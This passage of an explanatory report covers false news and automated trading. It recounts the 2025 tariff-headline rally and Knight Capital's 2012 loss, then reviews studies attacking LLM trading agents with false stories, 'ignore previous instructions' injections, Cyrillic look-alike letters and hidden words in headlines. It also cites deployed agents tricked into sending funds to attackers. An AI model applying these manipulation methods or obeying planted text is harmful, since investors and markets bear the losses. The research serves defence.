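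Newsrooms then spread the headline. A presenter on CNBC, a financial television channel, read it aloud at about 10:15, and another promised to look for its source. An employee then wrongly believed that someone had confirmed the report, and by 10:18 it was on screen in a banner. Reuters published it at 10:20, citing CNBC. At 10:33 CNBC broadcast the White House's denial, and Reuters later withdrew its story.

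Given these times, the newsrooms can have caused at most part of the rally. The index had nearly completed its ten-minute gain when the banner appeared, and Reuters published after that. Only CNBC's spoken remarks came while prices were still rising fast. The newsrooms did not start the rise, but they made a rumour look like confirmed news and may have slowed the correction.

How much automatic trading contributed to the crash is still as unclear as it was in 2013. Wealth Professional, summarising the Wall Street Journal, blames high-frequency trading set off by the headlines. People were certainly reacting too, since NPR reported that cheers broke out on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange at about 10:12.

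Nobody has established that there was an attacker, and the headline could instead have come from an exaggerated version of Hassett's answer. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China, but that does not show where the headline came from.

### Speed, trusted sources and human relays

Neither swing was especially fast by the standards of computer trading. The 2013 fall took about two minutes and the 2025 rise about ten, slow enough for people to take part but too fast for a correction to arrive in time. In 2013 the first clear denial came 132 seconds after the tweet, from a reporter at the Associated Press itself, and a correspondent inside the White House backed it up four seconds later. In 2025 the denial came 22 minutes after the first known post. That claim was about what one man was considering, and only the White House could settle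 it.

Automatic trading pauses did not help in 2013 because the 1% fall was too small to trigger them. At the time, trading in most American shares paused after a price move of 10% within five minutes. Tabb doubted that routine three-minute pauses would be workable, since traders can't tell in advance which reports are rumours. A three-minute pause would have lasted until the denial in 2013 but not until the one in 2025.

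Michael Gorham recalled at the CFTC meeting that during his 18 years at the CME, traders heard false rumours a couple of times a year that the president had been assassinated. The 2013 report, however, carried the Associated Press's name. Gautam Dhingra, who ran a hedge fund in Chicago, told reporters that the same tweet from him would not have crashed the market.

The 2025 headline at first had no such name behind it, and gained credibility as people repeated it. Evelyn Fuhrer told the CFTC committee in 2013 that the market "got lucky", because only one source carried the false report and traders could see that nobody else confirmed it. She feared that hackers would take over several news sources at once. In 2025 several sources carried the false headline without any known hack, because they were copying one another.

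Some firms' programs avoided the 2013 crash, according to Rogow, because they automatically checked the tweet against other verified sources, the number and location of related tweets, and the movement of the market. Nothing matched, so the programs stopped trading. But by 10:20 on the morning of the tariff headline, most of those checks would have supported the rumour, because many accounts were repeating it, a television channel and a news agency had reported it, and prices were far higher than before.

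The people who passed the headline on could have stopped it, but most of their evidence came from the rumour itself. Jonathan Corpina, a trader on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange in 2013, found better evidence by telephoning a client who worked two blocks from the White House. The client was looking at the building and told him that nothing was going on.

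## What does Knight Capital's 45-minute loss show?

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market over 45 minutes, and it eventually lost more than $460 million on them. The failure involved neither AI nor an attacker, but it shows what can happen when a program's wrong output goes straight to the market and nothing in the firm's systems can stop it.

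The cause of Knight's loss is also far better documented than the cause of the crash after the hacked tweet. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### The router and the old code

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its main systems for sending orders to the market was SMARS, a router that split a customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges and other venues where shares were available. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten child orders for 100 shares each.

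The router also has to stop once the customer has all the shares. An old function in SMARS, called Power Peg, did this by counting the shares traded for each parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight's programmers moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code, and nobody retested Power Peg. The function could no longer detect when an order was complete, but this did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on.

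In 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determines which code handles an order. A "yes" started the new code on an updated server, but it started Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, beginning on 27 July. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

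### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers processed their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it would have sent ten child orders, then ten more, and so on. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

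Power Peg processed 212 customer orders, from which the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight therefore made about 19,000 trades for each customer order, and nearly 1,500 trades a second overall. These rates use the trade count in the SEC's settlement, which puts the number of orders sent only in the "millions". The SEC's press release (2013) instead gives "more than 4 million" as the number of orders sent.

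Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%. A firm that buys this heavily drives up the price it pays and loses money if the price falls back before it can sell. The final loss was about 7% of the two positions combined, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

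### Why the warnings changed nothing

The first signs appeared at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began sending automatic emails about some other customer orders, which were meant for pre-market trading. By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff. The emails referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the function that was about to cause the loss. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening.

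Senior staff saw that something was wrong when the market opened. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, which Knight's unwanted positions would have passed in about one second at their average rate of growth that morning.

Passing the limit had no effect on the router because PMON only monitored trading. Staff had to notice a problem, understand it and act, whereas an automatic control would have blocked further orders once the limit was reached. PMON showed trades only after they had taken place, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. Its figures also became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The SEC noted that some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups shut down automatically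 at a preset limit on profit and loss, but the router had no such control.

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a reasonable response to a fault that appears just after an update. But incoming orders still had the flag, and those servers also had the old code, so more orders set off Power Peg.

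Knight's staff could have stopped the orders by disconnecting the router, even before anyone had found the cause. Forty-five minutes was enough time to do that, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, let alone a duty to stop operations at once, as aircraft carrier crews have.

Knight's customer interface, its order management system and its system for trading inside the firm all tested orders and could block bad ones before they reached the router. The customers' orders passed because nothing was wrong with them, and the error arose after the last test.

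Another control kept purchase orders from being priced more than 9.5% above the best offer, and sale orders from being priced more than 9.5% below the best bid. It exempted orders that Knight received before the market opened and that were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders. Even without this exemption, the control would have let wrong orders through in any stock whose price moved by less than 9.5%.

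### What the Market Access Rule requires

Knight's controls were supposed to meet the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the rule for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let their customers do so. It was fully in force by the end of November 2011, eight months before the failure.

The SEC's Market Access Rule requires pre-trade controls, which are automatic limits that can block an order before it reaches the market. A broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because they exceed a price or size limit or look like duplicates. The price and size limits can apply to each order or to all orders sent over a short period.

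Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably have let nearly all of them through. A limit on the total sent over a short period, such as one minute, could have stopped them.

The SEC found that Knight needed a control just before orders left for the market, because the router itself created orders. One such control would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If 1,000 shares go in and 50,000 come out, the router has made a mistake, whatever the reason.

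| Duty under the rule | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Block mistaken or duplicate orders | No adequate control between the router and the market |
| Block orders that exceed preset capital limits | No firm-wide limit that could stop orders |
| Manage the other risks of market access | No second check on new code, no retest of old code, no guidance for incidents |
| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete document, inaccurate in places |
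| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews that never considered a router malfunction |
| Have the chief executive certify that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

This was the SEC's first case under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight also broke rules on short selling, because its router sent short sales without marking them and Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares.

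Knight's failed reviews are relevant to anyone auditing a chain of programs. Its compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Daniel Hawke, who ran the SEC's market abuse unit, said in the press release that brokers should instead ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

In October 2011, before its 45-minute loss, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using test data from a weekend disaster drill when the market opened on Monday. Its program generated price quotes from that data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. This accident is closer to an attack with false information than the 45-minute loss is, because the program's input was wrong. Knight changed that system and added a check of the test data to a list, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. It also had no way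 to test whether they were relying on out-of-date data.

### The rule since 2013

The rule's main requirements are still in place. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains how SEC staff interpret the rule but does not amend it.

In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing two other trading rules, including one that protects the best prices displayed on other exchanges. The proposal would also amend the Market Access Rule, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes the changes as conforming amendments, needed because the rule refers to provisions that the SEC would delete. Comments were due by 17 August, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) reported that a senior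 SEC official expected the repeal in the first quarter of 2027.

Brokers still break the rule in ways similar to Knight's. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, lists failings it has found at unnamed firms. Some had set limits that were unreasonable for their business. Others had excluded certain order types from their price controls, which is how Knight's 212 orders escaped the price cap. Some relied on an exchange's or a supplier's tools without understanding how they worked, or ran several controls without considering a customer's activity as a whole.

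FINRA distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order outright, from soft blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. FINRA recommends that employees record why they released an order and that a supervisor review the reasons separately.

### Would these controls stop an attacker?

The position of a control matters as much in an attack as in an accident, because a control can catch only the errors that arise before it. If a filter approves a news article and an agent then decides what to trade, the filter cannot catch a bad decision by the agent. The operator needs another control between the agent and the market, just as Knight needed one after its router.

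Comparing inputs with outputs is less useful against an attacker. It would have worked at Knight because the customers' orders were genuine. It could also catch some prompt injection, such as when a customer asks an agent to buy 10 shares and hostile text leads it to buy 10,000. But it doesn't help when the input is false, as with the invented arrest, because the sale matches the input. It also doesn't help when a customer has told an agent to trade as it sees fit, because there is no specific order to compare with the trades.

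Limits on size and speed work best against very large failures like Knight's. An attacker has a reason to stay below those limits. Suppose a firm's trading program can sell up to $2 million of shares without approval, and it holds $1.5 million of shares in the company named in the false arrest story. The program sells them all in one order at the market price. Every control allows the order because it is not too large, does not duplicate another and has a normal price. If the false story has already pushed the price down by 10% and the price then recovers, the firm has lost $150,000.

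The limit is still useful because it caps what the firm can lose on one false story. But an attacker can try again the next day with another story, or affect many firms at once. If 100 firms each sell $1.5 million of the same shares, the market has to absorb $150 million of selling even though no firm has passed its limit. Pre-trade controls apply broker by broker, so they don't limit total sales across the market. Market-wide trading halts can respond to the resulting fall in price only after it has begun.

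An attacker may also try to change the limit. FINRA criticises firms that have no proper process for approving temporary increases in credit or capital limits, or for reversing them afterwards. Such a process would have made little difference at Knight, because the router had no firm-wide limit to raise. It matters much more for an agent that can change its own settings, because text that misleads the agent into a bad trade could also mislead it into raising the limit first. The limit therefore has to be in a system that the agent cannot alter.

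Knight's 97 emails also have no obvious equivalent in an attack that uses false information. They were sent because a program had detected an error. When every program works as intended, there may be no error message. Staff who see an unexpected position can still stop trading before looking for the cause, which is even more important when an attacker may be sending more false reports while they investigate.

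Monitoring is more useful against attacks than Knight's case might suggest. A control that checks one order, or one minute of orders, will miss small trades spread over weeks or across many accounts, but a later review may find the pattern. FINRA faults firms that fail to review completed trades for possible manipulation. Such a review can't undo the first trades, but the firm can use it to tighten its controls before the attacker returns.

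Criminals already spread trades across accounts in this way without AI. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes a growing number of schemes that use stolen logins to take over customers' brokerage accounts. Some criminals use the login of a broker's representative, which opens every account that person handles. They then trade through those accounts to push up the prices of small companies' shares or thinly traded options.

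In the same report, FINRA suggests that brokerage firms keep AI agents out of trading and payment systems altogether, keep detailed logs of what the agents do, and make clear who has the authority to shut them down.

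## Can false news steer trading agents built on language models?

The controls that would have stopped Knight Capital do little against a false story, because the resulting trade can look normal. The danger therefore depends largely on how readily a trading agent acts on false news. Since late 2025, several research groups have tested this by putting false items into the feeds of agents in simulated markets. The agents often changed their decisions, but it is much less clear whether those changes lost their owners money or would make money for an attacker.

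### A trading agent in 130 lines of code

Wang and Saxena ran the most detailed of these tests, in which the attacker can only post text publicly. The target agent is about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The program gives the model one company's recent prices, technical indicators such as moving averages, the agent's cash and holdings, and a block of news. It also instructs the model to trade in the direction of the trend. The model must answer buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares.

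Wang and Saxena chose a small, fast model because news loses its trading value within minutes and ordinary investors want an agent that costs almost nothing to run.

The study uses 62 false news items. Twenty-five cover five techniques: a single false fact, a vague claim that opinion has turned, a one-sided selection of evidence, an invented panel of technical indicators, and several supposed sources that all reach the same conclusion. The other 37 imitate events that often move share prices, such as takeover rumours and drug approvals. For comparison, the study also includes 20 planted instructions, or prompt injections. In total, it covers about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 American stocks.

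### What counts as a success

For each stock, Wang and Saxena recorded what the agent decided on ordinary news. They then added one hostile item, ran the agent again several times, and counted how often the decision changed:

ASR = (1/R) × Σ 1[dᵣ ≠ d₀]

ASR is the attack success rate and R is the number of runs, which was ten in the main test. The decision without the hostile item is d₀, and dᵣ is the decision in run r with the item added. The term 1[dᵣ ≠ d₀] equals 1 if the decisions differ and 0 otherwise. If the agent would have held, and a false item makes it sell in seven runs out of ten, the rate is 70%. A change in the number of shares also counts as a success, but the action itself changed in 95% of successes.

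A language model can give different answers to the same question, so some decisions might have changed even without an attack. To check, Wang and Saxena ran the agent 150 times without any hostile item, and its decision never changed.

The formula measures changed decisions, which are not always harmful. In the main test the agent owned no shares, and its instructions describe selling as a way to close a position. An agent that switches from "hold" to "sell" may therefore have nothing to sell, but the switch still counts as a success.

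### False reports and planted instructions

False information changed 62% of decisions on average, and planted instructions changed 14%. One of the four kinds of planted instruction tried to misuse the agent's tools, but this agent had no tools. Excluding that kind raises the 14% to 16%.

| Hostile item | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Single false fact | 79.1% |
| Invented indicator panel | 64.8% |
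| Several supposed sources | 61.6% |
| One-sided evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claim about opinion | 50.7% |
| Planted instructions | 13.8% |

Two of the false facts changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. One was the arrest of the chief executive, and the other was the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue.

When Wang and Saxena tested the imitations of real events, stories that made definite claims worked better than stories about mood. Regulatory and legal stories changed 67% of decisions, while stories about a collapsing or rising reputation changed 26%. Results for individual stories varied widely. A rumour about export controls succeeded 87% of the time, but a report of an SEC investigation succeeded only 29% of the time. When a decision changed, it moved in the direction the story suggested 87% of the time, so an attacker could usually predict which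 way the agent would trade.

The number of runs makes these results look more reliable than they are. All 3,750 runs behind the 62% figure used the same trading day, so they are variations on only 15 starting decisions, ten to hold and five to buy.

The gap between 62% and 14% also does not show that false reports generally work better than planted instructions. Wang and Saxena used familiar "ignore previous instructions" wording and did not adapt it to the agent. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order when they tested a team of agents built on GPT-4.1, using Bitcoin and four large American companies in the first three months of 2026. Replacing a tenth of the news articles with false ones succeeded on 22% of days when the attacker wanted a sale and 19% when the attacker wanted a purchase. Instructions added to social media posts succeeded on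 30% and 24%, respectively, but the differences between the two methods were too small to be statistically reliable.

Na and colleagues also count successful attacks more strictly. The system has to make the particular decision the attacker wanted, and they leave out days when it would have made that decision anyway. The stricter count, the different model and the extra agents may explain part of the difference between their 19–22% and Wang and Saxena's 62%.

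### What the agent was about to do

The choice of stock mattered more than the technique. False information changed 34% of decisions on Microsoft and 87% on Amazon, partly because the agent had different plans for different stocks.

The invented indicator panel shows this most clearly. It changed 91% of decisions to hold but only 12% of decisions to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that invented figures can create a reason to trade but cannot contradict a purchase that the real indicators support. A simpler explanation is that they wrote the panel to look favourable, so it gave an agent already about to buy no reason to change its decision. The 12% is therefore weak evidence of resistance, and an unfavourable panel would have been a fairer test.

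False facts changed every planned purchase and 69% of decisions to hold. They changed no decisions by agents that already owned the stock, because those agents were already planning to sell and the false news was bad.

The owner's settings made a difference too. In a test on five stocks, false news changed 70% of the decisions made by an agent told to trade aggressively, and 28% of those made by an agent told to trade only on strong evidence. The cautious agent kept all its decisions on the three stocks it had planned to hold, but false news still changed 70% of its decisions on the two it had planned to buy.

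### Sources, urgency and company names

Wang and Saxena also reworded their news items to see what the model was responding to. The false report of an arrest changed every decision when it included a named source and an urgent phrase such as "breaking". When they removed either one but kept the claim the same, the report changed no decisions. Describing the report as unconfirmed reduced its effect but didn't eliminate it.

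This is the study's most striking result but also one of its least secure, because it rests on one stock and five runs of each version. Wang and Saxena also cite a study of forecasting models in which the supposed publisher of a false article made no difference. Even if the effect is real, it gives the operator little help, because an attacker can easily add a source and an urgent phrase, and genuine breaking news has them too.

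The agent usually noticed which company a story was about. When Wang and Saxena gave it a false story naming a different company, only 7% of decisions changed. Most of those changes involved related businesses. For example, false stories about Apple, Tesla or Amazon changed 32% of decisions on the chipmaker NVIDIA. An attacker therefore has to write a separate post for each company, which takes little effort.

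Even with up to 240 other headlines in the feed, the false item changed every decision on the three stocks in this test. But the added headlines were general market commentary, repeated from a pool of twelve, and none contradicted the false story. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that real reporting about the same company would be a harder test for the attacker.

### Do better models resist?

A larger model helped against some attacks but not others. Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest items on three OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs of each combination.

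| Model | False facts | Vague claim | Indicator panel | Several sources | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

Two of the five items were false facts, so the averages count that kind twice. GPT-4o ignored the invented panel every time. Its input included real indicators to compare with the panel, but nothing to compare with the report of an arrest. GPT-5, a newer model that reasons before it answers, ignored the false facts on the two stocks where it had no position but often acted on them on the others. The invented panel worked better on GPT-5 than on either older model.

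Some of the changes in GPT-5's decisions may be due to chance. Users cannot turn down the randomness of its answers, so Wang and Saxena took the most common of three answers as its normal decision. They checked for random changes only in GPT-4o-mini.

For all of their results so far, Wang and Saxena placed the false item after the ordinary news, in a block marked as adversarial. A cautious model might discount the item because of this artificial format alone, so they repeated the test with the item as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed.

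| Model | Marked as adversarial | Blended into the feed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked completely safe in a test that marked its attacks. The item also moved from the end of the feed to the beginning, so the label may not explain the whole difference. The rates of 46–72% are for the 12 event stories that had worked best on the main agent, tried on three stocks. An average false story would probably succeed less often.

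### Would a team of agents do better?

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three kinds of team, all ending in a trader with the same instructions. In the first, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader. In the second, three analysts separately assess the company's finances, its technical indicators and market sentiment, and an aggregator combines their views for the trader. In the third, three analysts debate over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

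| Arrangement | Attack success rate | Rate against the team's own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | – |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Separate analysts with an aggregator | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

These figures come from eight stocks and five hostile items, so the single agent's rate differs from the 62% in the main test. The last column accounts for the possibility that a team simply trades less than a single agent, which would make it look resistant when scored against the single agent's decisions.

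None of the teams removed the false story, which appeared in at least one analyst's or evaluator's output in every run. With the aggregator, the trader received a cautious summary and usually did not act on it. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until three experts seemed to agree on it.

The 9% is encouraging, but Wang and Saxena did not test how the same team responds to dramatic news that is true. Its analysts all read the same feed and could not look anything up, so a report of a real arrest in the same words would presumably have led the aggregator to write the same cautious summary and the trader to ignore it. On ordinary news the team traded only one of the eight stocks, which is little evidence of how it would handle a real emergency. The team may protect its owner mainly by being slow to act on any surprising report.

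A second study, *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026), gave its agents better evidence. It fed hostile social media posts about Apple to agents trading in November 2021. Only the social media analyst read the posts, while other analysts had clean news and the company's financial accounts. When 30% of the posts it read were fake and negative, a single agent doing all the jobs returned 5.6 percentage points less over the month than in a run without fakes. The shortfall was 3.2 points for a team with one coordinator, 1.4 for a team with two, and 0.6 for a team with three coordinators who each covered a different mix of topics.

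The order at that level stayed the same when Sua and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. But when 75% of the posts were fake, the one-coordinator Qwen team lost more than the single agent did. The study covers one stock in one month, and Sua and colleagues note that persistent bad news might have a different effect in a falling market, where it could turn out to be right.

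Na and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of agents is inherently robust. Majority voting, for instance, protects a team only while most of its members are unaffected. In their main system, a risk manager agent made the final decision. An attacker who could tamper with that agent's input got the desired decision at least 95% of the time, whatever the other agents had concluded. Such tampering requires access inside the system, which someone posting false news does not have.

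### Why a filter that reads only the text falls short

An operator might instead filter out false stories before they reach the agent. Wang and Saxena argue that this cannot work well if the filter considers only the text. Such a filter is a function D(x) that returns 1 to block a text x or 0 to let it through. Whether an arrest happened is not a property of the text, so if a false report of an arrest and a true one have the same text, D(x) has the same value for both.

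Real reports are seldom identical, but the argument also applies to similar ones. Suppose ten false and ten true reports of arrests are alike in every feature the filter measures. A filter strict enough to block nine of the false reports will also block about nine of the true ones. It can block a larger share of false reports than of true ones only to the extent that the false ones are written differently.

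Wang and Saxena did not run a filter on a large sample of real and false news, so their study doesn't measure how differently the two are written. Their evidence on this is indirect. The source and the urgent phrase that made their false report effective are also normal features of breaking news. A filter could still catch some attacks, such as those with odd spelling or an implausible source, but a careful forger can copy the style of a news agency, and language models make that easy.

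The argument doesn't apply to a defence that also considers who published the report, whether separate outlets confirm it, or what the market data show. Nor does it apply to hostile instructions, which often do look different from news. Wang and Saxena recommend that anyone testing a defence report both the remaining attack success rate and the share of genuine news that the defence blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the first measure alone.

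### Changed decisions and lost money

A single false news story had almost no effect on the owner's wealth. Wang and Saxena simulated accounts that traded six stocks over two months, each with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 borrowed. Compared with no false news, the average account ended $30 better off after one favourable false story and $125 better off after one false report of an arrest. Ordinary share price movements outweighed the effect of one unwanted trade.

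Repeating the attack every day gave the attacker lasting influence over what the agent owned, but not over whether it made money. False good news left the average account $1,309 better off, largely because of a $4,904 gain on the chipmaker Micron. False reports of arrests cost the average account $309 because they kept the agent from owning stocks that were rising.

The attacker receives none of this money and has to trade separately to profit. Wang and Saxena estimate that an attacker who traded ahead of the agent might make around $10 for each agent that acts on the story, so the scheme pays only if very many agents read it.

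Na and colleagues also found that the share of decisions an attack changes is a poor measure of the damage it does. Their attack on the risk manager changed 97% of decisions, but the typical successful attack had no effect on the final value of a $100,000 portfolio. The average loss per attempt was $43.

### Headlines with invisible changes

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) reports larger losses from an attacker who can edit real headlines, who could be a rogue editor or someone who intercepts the feed. Human readers can't see the edits. In one version, the attacker replaces letters in a company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same, so the program discards the headline because it can't match it to the company. In the other, the attacker hides gloomy words in the web page's code. A browser doesn't display them, but the program reads them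 and gives good news a bad score.

The target was a more conventional program than an agent that decides for itself. It combined a price forecast with tone scores from FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text. Starting with $1 million and trading ten large American stocks, it gained 19.2% without interference over 14 months from February 2024. Rizvani and colleagues then reran those 14 months thousands of times, each time altering one company's headlines on a single day.

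The Cyrillic letters made the matching step fail for 99% of headlines and reduced the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points. The hidden words reduced it by an average of 3.2 points. In the worst case, altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024 reduced the return by 17.7 points, almost the entire profit. Rizvani and colleagues describe this as a loss of annual return, but the figures in their tables are total returns over the 14 months.

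Some of the attacks increased the owner's returns. Altering NVIDIA's headlines on 29 February, one day after the worst case for Tesla, raised the final return by 4.6 points. Each changed trade affects how much cash the program has for the next one, so small differences can grow over a year. The attacker would have no obvious way to tell beforehand which day's attack would do the most harm. The owner might never notice the loss, since the program usually still made a profit.

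Other models were also vulnerable, though not equally. OpenAI's o3 matched 97% of ordinary headlines and 88% of headlines with Cyrillic letters to the right company. The newer GPT-5's accuracy fell from 95% to 50%.

Unlike an ordinary false report, these edits leave traces in the text that a program can find. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small filter that changes Cyrillic look-alikes back to Latin letters. It took less than a tenth of a second per headline and stopped every such attack they tried. But attackers could switch to other look-alike characters, and three of the four popular tools for collecting web text that the team examined leave hidden words in place.

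### Attackers with more access

Two further studies tested attackers who can do more than post or edit news. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared false news with tampering inside the operator's system, using about 100 American stocks over one October. It tested one agent that chooses its own steps and another that follows a fixed sequence. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated attacker that rewrites real news, observes how the agent responds and favours the methods that have worked. The attacker can also alter part of the agent's instructions. The study tested it on 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023.

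| Study and target | What the attacker does | Return without attack | Return with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, flexible agent | Replaces news and social media posts | 11.59% | 5.26% |
| Yan and colleagues, flexible agent | Falsifies the agent's record of its holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% |
| Yan and colleagues, fixed-sequence agent | Falsifies the agent's record of its holdings | 0.91% | −61.02% |
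| Liu and colleagues, Bitcoin agent | Adds rewritten news and alters instructions | 23.50% | 22.27% |

The 61% loss occurred because the false record showed that the agent still owned a stock, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed short selling, so the agent built up a very large bet against the stock while the price was rising. The flexible agent's record wrongly showed that it never owned any of the stock, so it kept buying, and it made money because the price rose. Neither result depends on false news, and an attacker would need to get inside the operator's system to cause either one.

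False news did less damage. The flexible agent returned 11.59% with genuine news and less than half that with false news. With no news at all it returned 7.81%, so the false stories left it about 2.5 points worse off than reading nothing. The simulation left out trading costs.

The automated attacker changed 16 of the Bitcoin agent's 60 decisions (26.67%) and reduced its return by just over one percentage point. Liu and colleagues also tested three rival methods, the best of which changed 13 decisions. The agent's return rose under all three, to between 40% and 53%. Two months of trading in one asset is too short a test to show how much harm an attack does, because hostile news can double the agent's profit.

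Giving the agent a summary of recent prices, and of what had followed similar periods in the past, cut the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11. The summary helps against a false story that conflicts with the market's recent behaviour. It is less useful against a false report of a sudden event, such as an arrest, because past prices would not reveal the event even if it were real.

### From the simulator to a real account

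Most of these tests assume that the false item reaches the agent. Sua and colleagues state this assumption, and Wang and Saxena put their hostile text directly into the agent's input. Liu and colleagues made their false items compete with real news in a pool that the agent searched, and 69% of what it retrieved was false, but they had placed the items in that pool themselves. On the open internet, most posts never get into anyone's feed. If a post had a one-in-twenty chance of reaching an agent, a 62% success rate would fall to about 3% (0.05 × 62%). An attacker could improve those odds by posting many times.

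The agents also differ from those that brokerage customers can now use. Wang and Saxena's main agent had no tools, so it could not search for a company statement before it traded. An agent with web access could, but its owner would have to make sure it waited for the search results. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, Wang and Saxena found none that both verified where a story came from and compared it with other outlets' reports.

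The newest models in these tests are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are older or smaller than the GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5 families. The measured percentages may not apply to those families, but it would be unwise to assume that the newer models are safe, because GPT-5 did no better on average than GPT-4o, and much worse than o3, at recognising altered company names.

Most finance professionals who answered a survey by Rizvani and colleagues thought it realistic that manipulated news could lead an AI system into a wrong trade. Of the 83 people invited, 27 replied, most of them from asset managers and hedge funds. Nine considered the threat very realistic and 15 somewhat realistic. About 70% said using AI to score or trade on news was at least somewhat common in their industry. These are the opinions of a small group that chose to reply, and the survey did not count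 actual attacks.

Na and colleagues cite six-figure losses by deployed agents that control money, including cases in which hostile input led an agent to transfer funds to an attacker. In those cases, the attacker did not need the market to move.

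## What if thousands of systems read the same false report?

In the simulations, one false story barely changed the wealth of a single agent's owner. The danger to the market depends on fan-out, the number of downstream systems that act on one output. If 10,000 agents each make a small mistake, their trades may largely cancel out or add up to one very large order.

### How disagreement keeps prices steady

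When traders read the same news, some think it is bad, some think the price already reflects it, and some don't see it until the evening. Someone who wants to sell can therefore usually find a buyer at nearly the same price. Wang and Saxena argue that agents could remove much of this variety of reactions, because thousands of them may read the same feeds using a few similar models.

Suppose 10,000 agents each trade $16,000 of the same stock, roughly what false good news led Wang and Saxena's agent to spend. If each agent independently chose at random whether to buy or sell, one side would typically outnumber the other by about 100 agents (the square root of 10,000), leaving $1.6 million of unmatched orders. If one post led them all to buy, the unmatched orders would total $160 million.

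*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) applies this reasoning to trades that do not push a price back towards its correct value. Such trades cancel out if they are independent but not if they are correlated, however many agents there are. In its tests, leading models' trades of this kind were significantly correlated, and more so for more capable models. An investor could therefore gain by switching to a better model, but the market could become less stable if everyone switched.

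Wang and Saxena's earlier review, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), cites a measurement from a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters had equally correlated errors, the correlation would be about 0.68, and a thousand such forecasters would still be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

There is less evidence about how real customers' agents would react. The same false stories changed the decisions of models from three companies, usually in the direction of the story. But real owners choose different settings, hold different stocks and run their agents at different times. Wang and Saxena assume that many agents read the same feed under nearly identical policies, but did not measure how many do.

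### How far would the price move?

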